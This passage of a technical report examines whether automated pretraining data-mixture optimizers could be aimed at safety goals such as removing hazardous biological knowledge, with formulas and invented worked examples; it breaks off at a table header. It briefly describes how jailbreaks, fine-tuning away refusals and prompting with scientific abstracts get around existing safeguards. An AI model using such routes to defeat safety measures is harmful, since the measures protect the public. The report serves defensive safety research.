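# Using automated data-mixture optimization for AI safety goals

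## What data-mixture optimization is and what a safety target would mean

Data-mixture optimization uses automatic methods to choose what share of a language model's training text comes from each source, such as web pages, computer code and scientific papers. Developers use it to get a more capable model from the same amount of computing. In principle, the same methods could serve a safety goal, such as producing a model that knows less about making biological weapons but is otherwise about as good. Whether they could do this in practice is an open question, and most of the relevant evidence comes from research done for other purposes.

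### Mixtures and proxy models

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training, when it learns from an enormous body of text to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Its error on this task is called the loss. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one hundredth gives a loss of 4.6. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, which developers use to turn the pretrained model into an assistant that follows instructions but refuses some of them.

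Developers sort the pretraining text into domains, which are groups of documents that share a source, topic or format. The mixture is the share of training tokens that comes from each domain. Suppose a developer holds 900 billion tokens of web text, 80 billion of code and 20 billion of biology papers, and has enough compute to train on 100 billion. Sampling in proportion to size gives the mixture (0.90, 0.08, 0.02). The mixture (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) takes the same compute and contains five times as much biology. A mixture with 30 percent biology would need 30 billion biology tokens, but only 20 billion exist, so the model would see each paper one and a half times on average. Text loses value after a few repetitions, so *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), the mixing framework behind the open model family Olmo 3, limits how often any domain may repeat.

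*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the search for a mixture as a two-level problem. The inner level trains a model on a given mixture. The outer level looks for the mixture whose trained model has the lowest loss on text held back from training. This search takes a lot of compute because every step of the outer level requires a complete training run.

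Even in the toy example, pretraining a full-size model on every mixture would be too expensive. If shares move in steps of ten percentage points, three domains allow 66 mixtures. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) puts the pretraining of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at about 1.05 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). At $2 per GPU-hour, the price assumed in the developers' own report, *Olmo 3* (2025), pretraining a model of that size on each of the 66 mixtures would cost nearly $140 million. With 24 domains and the same steps, there are about 93 million mixtures.

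Developers therefore search with proxy models, small models whose results are used to predict how the full-size model would respond to the same data. They train a swarm of proxies, each on a different mixture, fit a formula that predicts a proxy's score from its mixture, and pick the mixture with the best predicted score. *LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) reports that a proxy with 30 million parameters takes 0.2 GPU-hours, compared with 1,700 for a model with 4 billion. At that rate, a swarm of 512 proxies, the size used for 24 domains, takes roughly 100 GPU-hours. This approach is useful only if mixtures rank in much the same order on small models as on large ones.

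The total computing required is greater than those figures because developers repeat the process whenever their data change. Morrison and colleagues found that experiments and failed runs made up 82 percent of the computing behind Olmo 3, and 97.5 percent in the stage that covers data mixing. This is mildly good news for a safety target, because a developer who has already trained a swarm could test the same proxies for dangerous knowledge and fit a second formula with little extra computing, if models that small show any such knowledge.

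### Hazardous knowledge and why developers would remove it early

Hazardous knowledge here means knowledge that would materially help someone cause mass harm. The standard examples are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some researchers add cyberattacks. An optimizer could use any measurement of how much of this knowledge a model has as a hazard score. A common choice is *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions cover material closely related to the dangerous knowledge but leave out the dangerous knowledge itself, because a public list of real weapons questions would help attackers. A model with a low score probably lacks the hazardous knowledge, but a model with a high score may still be unable to help anyone build a weapon.

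Most safeguards in use leave dangerous knowledge in the model and suppress its expression. Developers fine-tune a model to refuse dangerous requests, and they can also screen the inputs and outputs of a model they run on their own servers. Jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) keep getting past the refusals. Anyone who can download the model's weights avoids the screening and can fine-tune the refusals away. Unlearning methods try to erase knowledge from a finished model, but *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, cites earlier work in which the knowledge came back or useful abilities suffered.

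The alternative is to keep the material out of pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), from EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains open models, starts from the intuition that a model cannot reveal what it never learned, however thoroughly someone jailbreaks it. The study also reports limits to this approach. When the researchers put the relevant scientific abstracts in the prompt, the filtered models answered nearly as well as the unfiltered one. An attacker with enough good data can also train the knowledge back in. Early removal therefore increases the amount of fine-tuning someone needs to restore the knowledge. This protects most against people who lack the data or the skill, and not much against someone who knows which papers to put in the prompt.

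### From filtering to mixing

Developers usually keep harmful material out by data filtering, which means scoring each document for harmfulness and dropping those above a threshold. A filter gives the dropped material a weight of zero and leaves the proportions among the rest unchanged, whereas a mixer can set every weight to zero or higher. Suppose we split the biology papers in the example into 19 billion tokens of ordinary biology and 1 billion on making pathogens more dangerous. Both a filter and a mixer can set the weight of the dangerous papers to zero, but a mixer can also double the share of ordinary biology to make up for whatever the model loses.

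Existing optimizers already assign zero weight to some domains. Baniecki and colleagues fit a linear formula whose coefficients measure how much each domain contributes to the target score. They prove that the best mixture under their method drops every domain of below-average value, as long as the other domains contain enough text to fill the budget. If a hazard score replaced the benchmark, the same method would drop the domains that contribute to the hazard, whether or not they are useful.

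A mixer would choose data by its measured effects, whereas a filter relies on labels, which can mislead. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic built several classifiers for weapons-related text. The one that best recognized harmful documents in a synthetic test was a large model working from a written definition of harm. When they added it to their filter as a second step, the model they pretrained scored slightly higher on dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the synthetic documents differed from real ones. The problem appeared only when they trained a model and tested it, and an optimizer fitted to a hazard score would start by doing both.

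The more serious argument against data-mixture optimization seems to be its coarse granularity. EleutherAI's filter assessed more than 400 million documents individually, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filters individual tokens. The finest division in *LinMix* has 288 domains, each combining a topic with a format. A dangerous paper therefore shares its domain with many harmless ones, and the optimizer can reduce the hazard only by giving the whole domain less weight. One plausible compromise is for a classifier to sort documents into domains by apparent hazard and for the optimizer to set the weights.

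### The question in exact form

Write *p* for a mixture, *H(p)* for the hazard score of the full-size model trained on it, and *G(p)* for that model's loss on general tasks. Let *p₀* be the mixture that the developer would otherwise use, and ε the largest increase in general loss that the developer will accept. The task is then to

minimize *H(p)* subject to *G(p)* ≤ *G(p₀)* + ε

over all the mixtures that the available text can supply. Since nobody can afford to compute *H* and *G* for many mixtures at full size, an optimizer would replace both with formulas fitted to a swarm.

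As an invented example of the constraint, suppose the usual mixture gives a hazard score of 60 percent and a general loss of 2.50. Dropping all biology gives 30 percent and 2.60. Dropping only the dangerous papers and adding ordinary biology gives 35 percent and 2.51. If ε is 0.02, the best allowed mixture is the one with extra biology, because dropping all biology lowers the hazard score further but raises the general loss too much.

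The Anthropic researchers say they want the largest drop on harmful tests and the smallest drop on harmless ones. In general no single mixture achieves both, and they chose the trade-off by hand when they picked a threshold for their filter. Writing the harmless side as a constraint makes the developer state in advance how large a drop on harmless tests is acceptable. This also fits the advice in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that reports no new experiments. It recommends judging every change to the data on its target, neighboring abilities, safety and general language modeling, without letting a gain in one offset an unacceptable loss in another.

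The choice of what to include in *G* matters a good deal. When the Anthropic filter was too aggressive, the damage was mainly to harmless chemistry and biology. The objective in *Olmix* is bits per byte averaged over 52 tasks. Bits per byte measures how badly a model predicts the correct answer, per byte of that answer. If one biology task got worse by 0.1, the average would rise by only about 0.002. An optimizer that protected only the average could therefore sacrifice much of a model's biology knowledge and still satisfy the constraint, so neighboring knowledge (harmless, useful knowledge close to the hazardous kind) needs its own limit.

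A developer might target behavior that a model should show, such as honesty or a reluctance to sabotage its users' work, instead of knowledge that it should lack. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic suggest that filtering could help there too, if developers left out papers that describe how an AI system could deceive people and texts that encourage it to do so. But removing any particular fact doesn't guarantee good behavior, and adding good examples may do more than removing bad ones. Behavior is also harder to measure, because it varies with the situation more than answers to quiz questions do. EleutherAI remarks that filtering seems to work for biological knowledge but not for toxic language, so evidence about the two kinds of target should be kept separate.

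### What researchers have published

Published mixture optimizers aim at capability. The early and influential methods DoReMi and RegMix are based on prediction loss. *Olmix* targets mathematics, code and commonsense questions, and *LinMix* has similar targets. Industry practice looks similar where companies describe it. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes AutoMixer, a tool that trains about 60 small proxy models, each with roughly half a billion parameters, for each experiment and fits formulas to their scores on groups of capabilities. The survey by Chen and colleagues mentions safety only as something the mixture may indirectly help or hinder later.

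Safety experiments have filtered data using rules that people set by hand. EleutherAI's researchers combined a list of about 6,000 suspicious terms with a classifier, and the Anthropic team used a classifier and a threshold. Neither group searched over the proportions of the remaining data.

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) developed a method for reducing toxic language that is the nearest thing to a safety-driven optimizer for pretraining data. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a given training example counted for slightly more or less. They first tried something similar to reweighting, in which they ranked documents by their estimated effect on toxicity, removed the worst and trained again. Removing up to a tenth of the documents cut toxicity by at most 10 percent. Removing half cut it by 33 percent but worsened the model's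 perplexity, another measure of prediction error, by 21 percent.

They got much better results by locating individual tokens, about 2 percent of the total, and changing the training objective so that the model learned to give those tokens *low* probability. This reduced toxicity by as much as a factor of ten, and a small proxy model was enough to find the tokens for larger models. In effect, the tokens received a negative weight, which a data mixture cannot assign. The result is discouraging for reducing toxicity with domain weights, because even whole documents were too coarse a unit, and domains are coarser. It is less relevant to hazardous knowledge, which probably appears in fewer and more distinctive documents.

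Searches of the literature up to early December 2026 found no published work that fits a pretraining-mixture optimizer to a hazard score. In November 2026, Matlin and colleagues also used the toxicity study as their published example. A company with a swarm and a hazard test could still have run the experiment privately. EleutherAI noted in 2025 that developers who report filtering their data for safety describe neither their methods nor how much they remove. Any answer based on public evidence therefore has to combine mixing studies that did not measure hazard with studies that removed hazardous knowledge without optimizing the mixture.

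## How the optimizers choose a mixture

The survey by Chen and colleagues sorts the methods that learn a mixture from proxy models into two families. In one, the optimizer adjusts the domain weights while a single proxy trains, and the developer then uses those weights for the full-size model. The other uses predictions from a formula fitted to a swarm of proxies, as described earlier. Prediction is easier to aim at a safety goal because the formula can be fitted to any score measurable on a finished proxy, whereas adjusting weights during training requires a signal that is available at every step.

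### DoReMi: adjusting weights during one small run

DoReMi, published in 2023, adapts a technique called group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) applied group DRO to classifiers that do well on average but badly on rare cases. One of its datasets contained photographs of water birds and land birds, mostly against matching backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a water bird against a land background. A classifier trained in the ordinary way was right on 97 percent of test pictures overall, but on only 60 percent of those in the group it did worst on.

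Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, to which a small group contributes little. Group DRO minimizes the loss of whichever group is worst off:

min over *θ* of max over *w* of Σ *w_g* *L_g*(*θ*)

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *L_g* is the average loss on group *g*, and the weights *w_g* are non-negative and sum to one. For any given model, the maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. In practice, the algorithm alternates between shifting a little weight toward the groups with high loss and training the model for one step on the reweighted loss. After tuning both approaches, Sagawa and colleagues raised accuracy in the worst-performing group of bird pictures from 64 to 91 percent, while average accuracy fell from 97 to 93.5 percent.

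Group DRO produces a robust model, and the weights are a by-product. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, kept the weights and discarded the model. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture.
2. Train a proxy of the same size with group DRO, treating each domain as a group, and record the domain weights at every step.
3. Average the recorded weights over the whole run, and train the full-size model on data sampled in those proportions.

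In the second step, each batch contains equal amounts of every domain in expectation. For each domain *i* the algorithm computes the excess loss *λ_i*, which is the average over tokens of

max(proxy's loss − reference model's loss, 0)

and then updates the domain's weight *α_i*:

*α_i*′ = *α_i* exp(*η λ_i*)

new *α_i* = (1 − *c*) *α_i*′ / Σ *α_j*′ + *c*/*m*

The first line raises the weight of any domain where the proxy has a higher loss than the reference. The second rescales the weights to sum to one and mixes in a small equal share for each of the *m* domains, so no weight reaches zero. Xie and colleagues set *η* to 1 and *c* to 0.001. If three domains start at one third each and have excess losses of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, one update moves them to about 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26.

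Subtracting the reference model's loss from the proxy's separates text the proxy has yet to learn from text that is unpredictable. The gains were smaller when Xie and colleagues used the proxy's raw loss instead.

DoReMi used two 280-million-parameter models to choose a mixture of the 22 domains in the Pile, a public corpus, for training an 8-billion-parameter model. The large model scored 6.5 percentage points higher on question answering than one trained on the default mixture, and it reached that model's final accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Training the two small models took 8 percent of the compute needed to train the large one.

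Lowering a domain's weight does not necessarily make a model worse at that domain. DoReMi cut the combined share of the two PubMed domains, which hold biomedical papers and abstracts, from 19.2 percent to 1.6 percent, yet the large model predicted text from both better than the baseline did, as it did for all 22 domains. Xie and colleagues suggest that some domains need few samples and that learning carries over from others. Predicting biomedical text is different from knowing dangerous facts, but the result is a warning for anyone who hopes to remove knowledge by lowering a weight.

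DoReMi also can't use a hazard score, because it sets weights using only the losses on the training domains. If dangerous papers formed their own domain and the proxy model was slow to learn them, the algorithm would raise their weight. Its worst-case objective seems better suited to the other half of the safety problem, which is preserving the model's knowledge of a small neighboring field such as ordinary virology. Xie and colleagues make a similar point about fairness to minority groups.

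Later work found weaknesses in the update rule. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that DoReMi and several other methods all minimize an average loss under some implicit assumption about how loss depends on the mixture, and that they set the parameters of that assumption inaccurately. DoReMi's own experiments also suggest a problem, since using a proxy with 1 billion parameters instead of 280 million shifted weight to a different web corpus and produced a worse large model.

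### RegMix: predicting from many small runs

*RegMix* (Liu, Zheng et al., 2024) replaced the single long run with 512 very short ones. Each run trained a proxy model with 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens, drawn from a different mixture of 17 Pile domains. Together, the runs took about 2 percent of the compute used to train one model with 1 billion parameters.

Liu and colleagues drew the mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. They based it on the natural proportions (each domain's share of the available text) and varied how tightly the samples cluster around those proportions, so the mixtures ranged from nearly natural to dominated by a few domains.

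They then fitted a regression with the domain shares as inputs and a score as the output. The simplest version is linear:

*y* = *ω₀* + *ω₁p₁* + … + *ω_m p_m*

where *y* is the score, *p_j* is the share of domain *j* and the *ω*'s are fitted coefficients. They also used LightGBM, which adds up many small decision trees and can capture interactions between domains. Either way, a prediction costs almost nothing. Scoring a million candidate mixtures takes less than ten seconds on an ordinary processor, so the search is brute force. The final mixture is the average of the 100 best candidates, which is safer than trusting the single best one.

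In RegMix's main experiment, the score was the loss on general web text. Liu and colleagues trained 64 models with 1 billion parameters each on different mixtures, and the model trained on the predicted best mixture had the lowest loss. The choice of mixture mattered at that size, since the best and worst of the 64 models differed by as much as 14.6 points on a single task. RegMix matched or beat DoReMi with a tenth of the compute.

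A developer could replace the web loss with a hazard score and leave every other step unchanged. The result would still depend on mixtures ranking in the same order on small and large models, which Liu and colleagues call rank invariance. The survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that rank invariance is not guaranteed outside the model sizes and data already sampled.

### Data mixing laws: a formula for the loss

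RegMix lets the regression find the shape of the relationship between mixture and loss. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, a paper first posted in March 2024, proposed a specific shape. They trained small models on five mixtures of code and web text. After they subtracted a constant from the loss on each domain, the logarithm of what remained was a straight line in that domain's share. With three domains they compared four candidate formulas on 32 mixtures and settled on

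*L_i*(*p*) = *c_i* + *k_i* exp(*t_i1 p₁* + … + *t_im p_m*)

Here *L_i* is the loss on test text *i*, and *c_i* is the part of that loss that no choice of mixture can remove. The coefficient *t_ij* measures how training on domain *j* affects test text *i*, and is negative when the training helps. The factor *k_i* sets the scale.

Later papers write the same law as *c* + exp(*A*·*p*), where *A*·*p* is short for *A₁p₁* + … + *A_m p_m*. They can drop the factor *k* because the shares sum to one, so adding ln *k* to every coefficient has the same effect as multiplying the exponential by *k*. Which domains help therefore depends only on the differences between the entries of *A*. Moving some of the budget from a domain with a higher entry to one with a lower entry reduces the loss.

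In the earlier example with web text, code and biology, a fit to some biology test might give *c* = 1.5 and *A* = (0.2, 0.3, −2). The mixture (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) would then have a predicted loss of 1.5 + exp(0) = 2.50. The predicted loss would be 2.68 for (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and 2.73 for (0.90, 0.10, 0), which has no biology.

Most scaling laws in machine learning are power laws, but under a power law in a domain's share of the training data, the loss would go to infinity as that share approached zero. Ye and colleagues rejected this form because real losses stay moderate there, thanks to what the model learns from other domains. Finite predictions at zero are useful for a safety target, since the optimizer needs to evaluate mixtures with no dangerous text.

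The law is also very smooth near zero, which may be a problem. In the example, raising biology from nothing to 0.1 percent of the mixture changes the predicted loss by less than 0.003. If a few papers were enough to teach a model something dangerous, a fit like this would miss it. A much larger coefficient could capture the effect, but only if the swarm included mixtures with different shares in this tiny range.

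Ye and colleagues allowed for the possibility that the best mixture differs between small and large models. They trained models of four sizes, from 70 to 410 million parameters, on 20 mixtures. For each mixture, they extrapolated the loss first to a longer run and then to a larger model, and they fitted the mixing law to the extrapolated losses. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on their chosen mixture matched one trained on the default mixture in 73 percent of the steps.

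Ye and colleagues also applied the law to continued training, where too much new material damages what a finished model could do before. They took a model trained on the Pile, tried four mixtures of the Pile and Python code, and used the fitted law to predict the share of code at which the loss on the Pile would end up where it had started. The prediction was accurate. This use resembles the safety problem more closely, because both have the same kind of constraint on general loss, but the test involved only two domains and a model with 70 million parameters.

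Researchers have since refined the formula. The law in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) produced mixtures with lower prediction error than those from the exponential law or RegMix in all four settings tested. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) includes model size in the formula, because a law fitted at one size cannot be applied to another on its own. The exponential form is still used, notably in the mixer behind Olmo 3.

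### Olmix: the procedure behind Olmo 3

By 2026 there were many methods of this kind, and they differed in nearly every setting. Chen and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI compared the options one at a time, mostly on web text divided into 24 topics, and combined the best ones into *Olmix*.

**The swarm.** The law *c* + exp(*A*·*p*) has *m* + 1 unknowns for *m* domains, so a unique fit needs at least *m* + 1 proxies. Chen and colleagues tried one to five times that number with 6, 12, 18 and 24 domains. The error depended on the multiple but hardly on the number of domains, and it was close to zero when the multiple was three or more. They therefore recommend at least 3(*m* + 1) proxies, which is 75 for 24 domains. By this rule, a developer who splits dangerous biology into its own domain needs only three more proxies.

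For web topics, the best swarms were sparse, with many proxies trained without some of the domains. For hand-picked sources, including every source in every run worked better. Chen and colleagues suspect that some web topics are best left out, and that a swarm can show this only if some proxies train without them. The same reasoning would favor a sparse swarm for a hazard score.

**The regression.** *Olmix* fits a separate formula to each of its 52 tasks and averages the predictions. On mixtures held out from the fit, the predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual scores, compared with 0.87 when a single formula predicted the average directly. The separate formulas also produced a slightly better mixture. This design suits a safety target because a hazard test would add a 53rd formula, and each biology task would keep its own prediction.

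**The optimization.** The last step is to minimize

(1/*n*) Σ *f_i*(*p*) + *λ* Σ *p_j* ln(*p_j*/*q_j*)

subject to *p_j* ≤ *kN_j*/*R* for every domain.

The first term is the average predicted loss over the *n* tasks. In the second, *q_j* is the natural share of domain *j*, and the sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the mixture matches the natural one and grows as they diverge. The constraint limits repetition. *N_j* is the number of tokens available in domain *j*, *R* is the training budget in tokens, and *k* is the number of times the model may see the same text, usually four. With 20 billion biology tokens and a budget of 100 billion, biology is capped at 80 percent of the mixture, which hardly matters. With a budget of a trillion tokens, the cap falls to 8 percent.

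Chen and colleagues got better results when they applied the cap only at this last step and trained the proxies on mixtures that exceeded it. Restricting the swarm as well made the data for fitting the formulas less varied. By analogy, a developer working on a hazard score might want to train some proxies on a far higher proportion of dangerous text than any full-size model would ever get.

The KL penalty guards against errors in the predicted loss, which come from both the fit and the jump to a larger model. A search for the lowest predicted loss tends to end at a mixture where these errors make the prediction too low. The penalty requires a larger predicted gain before the optimizer moves far from the natural mixture. Without it, a standard solver can find the exact minimum, because the predicted loss is a convex function of the mixture. Chen and colleagues did this, and the exact solution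 had the lowest predicted loss, but a penalty with *λ* = 0.05 gave the better mixture when they trained models with 1 billion parameters. In the toy example, moving from the natural mixture (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) to (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) adds a penalty of 0.05 × 0.17, or about 0.008 bits per byte, so the move is worthwhile only if the formulas predict a bigger improvement than that.

I would expect the same thing to happen with a hazard score, and probably worse, if the score is noisier than a benchmark average.

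The penalty also has a side effect at zero. As a domain's share shrinks toward nothing, the slope of the penalty becomes infinitely steep, so the optimum always keeps a trace of every domain that has a natural share. For domains below their caps, setting the derivative to zero gives

*p_j* proportional to *q_j* exp(−*g_j*/*λ*)

where *g_j* is the rate at which predicted loss rises with the share of domain *j*. If one domain's rate is 0.1 higher than another's and *λ* is 0.05, its share relative to the other falls to exp(−2), or about 14 percent, of what it would naturally be. That is a large cut, but it is not removal. A developer who wants dangerous text gone would have to delete it beforehand or set its share in the reference mixture to zero, which makes any positive weight infinitely costly.

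*Olmix* also covers how to update a mixture as developers keep changing their data. Suppose a corpus has three domains with the mixture (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), and someone adds a fourth. Mixture reuse freezes the proportions among the first three and treats them as one block, so the new swarm is only needed to find the split between the block and the new domain. If the block gets 0.4 and the new domain gets 0.6, the full mixture becomes (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6). Over five changes that ended with 64 domains, mixture reuse took 216 proxy runs, 74 percent fewer than the 832 needed to start over each time, and kept 95 percent of the improvement over natural proportions.

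Reuse works less well when the old and new domains affect the same tasks. When Chen and colleagues added a large code collection, they got better results by also recomputing the weight of the web topic on software development. A developer who splits off dangerous biology should probably also recompute the weights of ordinary biology and medicine, since those domains would have to make up for the loss.

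### Mixers in 2026

The AI company Poolside used AutoMixer to choose the data for its coding model Laguna XS.2. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, each proxy trains on about 60 billion tokens, and the mixtures cover more than 50 groups of data. The *Olmix* rule would require 153 proxies for 50 groups, but AutoMixer uses about 60. It narrows the search by sampling only mixtures close to one the developers designed by hand.

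AutoMixer fits one formula to each of five capabilities: coding, mathematical reasoning, science knowledge, commonsense reasoning and general knowledge. It then maximizes a weighted sum of the predictions, with a KL penalty for moving away from the hand-designed mixture. Adding a hazard score with a negative weight would be a small change to the code. Choosing that weight would be harder, because a large enough gain in coding can offset an increase in hazard in a weighted sum.

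Poolside's results show this kind of trade-off among ordinary capabilities. In a trial with a 3-billion-parameter model, the optimized mixture raised the score on one coding benchmark by 43 percent and on a mathematics benchmark by 41 percent, relative to the hand-designed mixture. Scores also rose on coding benchmarks not used in the optimization. But scores on four reasoning benchmarks fell, by up to 6.8 percent. Poolside considers this unsurprising given the chosen objectives.

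*LinMix* changes how the swarm samples its mixtures. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (Baniecki et al., 2026) observes that a swarm is a classical problem in statistics, the design of experiments on ingredients whose shares sum to one, and takes a design from that field. Every domain has a cap, set so that the full-size model never sees the same text twice. To build a proxy's mixture, the method puts the domains in random order and fills each to its cap until the budget runs out. With four domains capped at 0.4 each and the order B, D, A, C, the mixture has 0.4 of B, 0.4 of D, 0.2 of A and no C. The next proxy uses the reverse order, so that it trains mostly on what the previous one left out.

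Almost every domain is therefore either at its maximum or absent, which makes its effect much easier to detect. A linear formula is enough, and the optimizer can find the best mixture without a search. It ranks the domains by their coefficients and fills them in that order.

The benefit is greatest when the domains are small. With 288 domains and 1,024 proxies, formulas fitted to Dirichlet mixtures predicted scores poorly, with a rank correlation of at most 0.39 with the actual scores. Those mixtures had to stay so close to the natural proportions that the proxies barely differed. *LinMix* could still fit a linear formula, and its mixtures raised benchmark accuracy by an average of 11 percent over the best nonlinear alternative.

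Dangerous text would make up a very small domain, so this design looks like the most promising of the published ones for a hazard score. The contrast between proxies would still be limited, because each domain's cap in the main experiments was about six times its natural share. A domain with 0.1 percent of the corpus would therefore vary only between zero and 0.6 percent of a proxy's training data.

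*LinMix* also shows how narrowly an optimizer can fit a mixture to its target. The HellaSwag benchmark tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation. With 24 topics and HellaSwag as the target, the linear formula raised four topics to their caps: health, home and hobbies, food and dining, and adult content. Baniecki and colleagues got a broader mixture, and better results, by assuming that each additional document from a domain is worth less than the one before.

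Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026) also take the single-run approach in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*. They found that DoReMi's weights swing widely during training and take a long time to settle. Their method learns a probability distribution over mixtures instead of a single set of weights. At each step, a small network takes the proxy's loss on every domain as input and outputs the parameters of that distribution. The algorithm draws a mixture from the distribution, trains the proxy on a batch with those proportions, and adjusts the small network to lower the loss on a validation set. The final mixture is the average of the learned distribution. The method matched RegMix's average accuracy with 0.8 percent of the training compute.

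Unlike DoReMi, this method lets the developer choose its target, the validation set. In principle that set could include hazardous text with the sign reversed, so that the optimizer would favor mixtures that make the proxy worse at predicting it. But the adjustment relies on the gradient of the validation loss, which measures how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each of the proxy's parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves every answer the same. A developer therefore could not use a WMDP accuracy score directly and would need a smooth substitute, such as the loss on the correct answers.

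## Theory: writing a safety goal into the optimizer

Suppose a developer has trained a swarm and fitted two formulas to it. One predicts the general loss *G(p)*, which should be low. The other predicts the hazard loss *S(p)*, the model's loss on the correct answers to dangerous questions, which should be high. Both formulas have the same mathematical form, so the same method can fit both. The developer still has to decide how to combine them, and the choice affects the resulting mixture more than one might expect.

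### Three objectives

The simplest option is a weighted sum:

minimize *G(p)* − *λS(p)*

Here *λ* is a price. With *λ* = 0.1, the developer accepts up to 0.1 of extra general loss for each unit of extra hazard loss. Another option is a constraint, which sets a floor *τ* under the hazard loss:

minimize *G(p)* subject to *S(p)* ≥ *τ*

The third is to compute the Pareto frontier, the set of mixtures where neither loss can improve without the other getting worse. The developer then picks one from the whole range of trade-offs. The problem as first written in this report also uses a constraint, but it limits the general loss and reduces the hazard as far as possible, instead of the reverse. Both versions lead to the same frontier.

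All three have precedents in fine-tuning. *BSO* (2026), a paper on training assistants to be both helpful and safe, describes the standard formulation as maximizing a reward for helpfulness under a safety constraint. One established method, Safe RLHF, trains separate models to score helpfulness and harm, and enforces the constraint by adjusting the penalty on harm during training. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) is closer to data mixing because it chooses the proportions of the datasets used to train a reward model (a model that scores an assistant's answers), using five criteria that include helpfulness and verbosity. The method traces out much of the frontier by giving one criterion a weight of 0.96 and each of the others 0.01, then changing which criterion gets the large weight.

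*MergeMix* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) optimizes data mixtures for mid-training, a stage after pretraining that uses carefully chosen data to strengthen particular abilities. It fits a separate predictor for each capability, such as mathematics or coding, and then searches for the mixture that maximizes any function of the predictions the developer chooses. The main experiments use a plain average. A developer could add a hazard floor just as easily, by rejecting any mixture predicted to fall below it.

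Once a model does no better on dangerous questions than one that never saw the relevant text, making it even worse at them has little value, but a weighted sum keeps rewarding the extra loss. A floor avoids this. The developer can train a few proxies without the dangerous text, measure their hazard loss and set *τ* near that level.

### Why a floor keeps the problem convex

The following is a derivation from the exponential mixing law of Ye and colleagues, and not a result that they published. Under that law the hazard loss is *c* + exp(*A*·*p*). For any floor *τ* above *c*, the constraint simplifies in two steps:

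*c* + exp(*A*·*p*) ≥ *τ*

exp(*A*·*p*) ≥ *τ* − *c*

*A*·*p* ≥ log(*τ* − *c*)

The left-hand side is a weighted sum of the domain shares, and the right-hand side is a fixed number. The floor is therefore a linear constraint, like a cap on how much code the mixture may contain.

This keeps the problem convex. A minimization problem is convex if its objective curves upward, like a bowl, and if the straight line between any two allowed mixtures contains only allowed mixtures. Any local minimum is then the global one, and standard software finds it reliably. Requiring a bowl-shaped function to stay above a floor usually breaks the second condition, because the allowed mixtures surround a hole. The exponential law avoids this because the hazard loss depends on the mixture only through the single number *A*·*p*.

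The same method works for several hazards. Biological, chemical and cyber hazards would each get a formula, a floor and a linear inequality, and the mixtures that satisfy all the inequalities form a convex region. A limit on how much worse the model may get at ordinary virology is also linear, with the inequality reversed. The developer should not set a single floor on the average of the hazard losses, though. An average of different exponentials depends on several numbers at once, so the constraint would not reduce to a linear inequality. It would also let a high loss on chemistry offset a low one on biology.

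In *Olmix*, Chen and colleagues already minimize a convex function under linear caps, using an off-the-shelf solver. Under the law they use, a hazard floor would add one constraint to that problem.

The weighted sum, by contrast, can have several local minima, because the general loss curves upward but subtracting the hazard loss adds a term that curves downward. A brute-force search like RegMix's would handle this when there are few domains. But as the example below shows, even a perfect search can give a poor answer because the objective itself is flawed.

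### A worked example

Take three domains with shares *w* for web text, *b* for ordinary biology and *v* for virology methods, meaning laboratory protocols that include dangerous ones. All the numbers are invented. Suppose the fitted formulas are

general loss = 0.60 + exp(−1.0*w* − 1.2*b* − 1.1*v*)

hazard loss = 0.50 + exp(−0.2*w* − 1.0*b* − 3.0*v*)

Biology data helps most with general tasks, and virology methods help slightly more than web text. Virology methods also add by far the most hazardous knowledge, although biology adds some too. The developer's usual mixture, (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), has a general loss of about 0.961 and a hazard loss of about 1.226.

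Now require a hazard loss of at least 1.26. The constraint becomes

−0.2*w* − 1.0*b* − 3.0*v* ≥ log(0.76) ≈ −0.274

Pure web text would give −0.2 on the left-hand side, which leaves a hazard budget of about 0.074 for the other domains. Each unit of share moved from web to biology uses 0.8 units of that budget and improves the general exponent by 0.2, or 0.25 per unit of budget. Moving it to virology uses 2.8 units and improves the exponent by 0.1, or only 0.036 per unit of budget. The whole budget should therefore go to biology, which gives it a share of 0.074/0.8, or about 0.093. The best mixture is about (0.907, 0.093, 0), and its general loss is still 0.961.

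Repeating the calculation with other floors gives the frontier:

| Hazard-loss floor | Web | Biology | Virology methods | General loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
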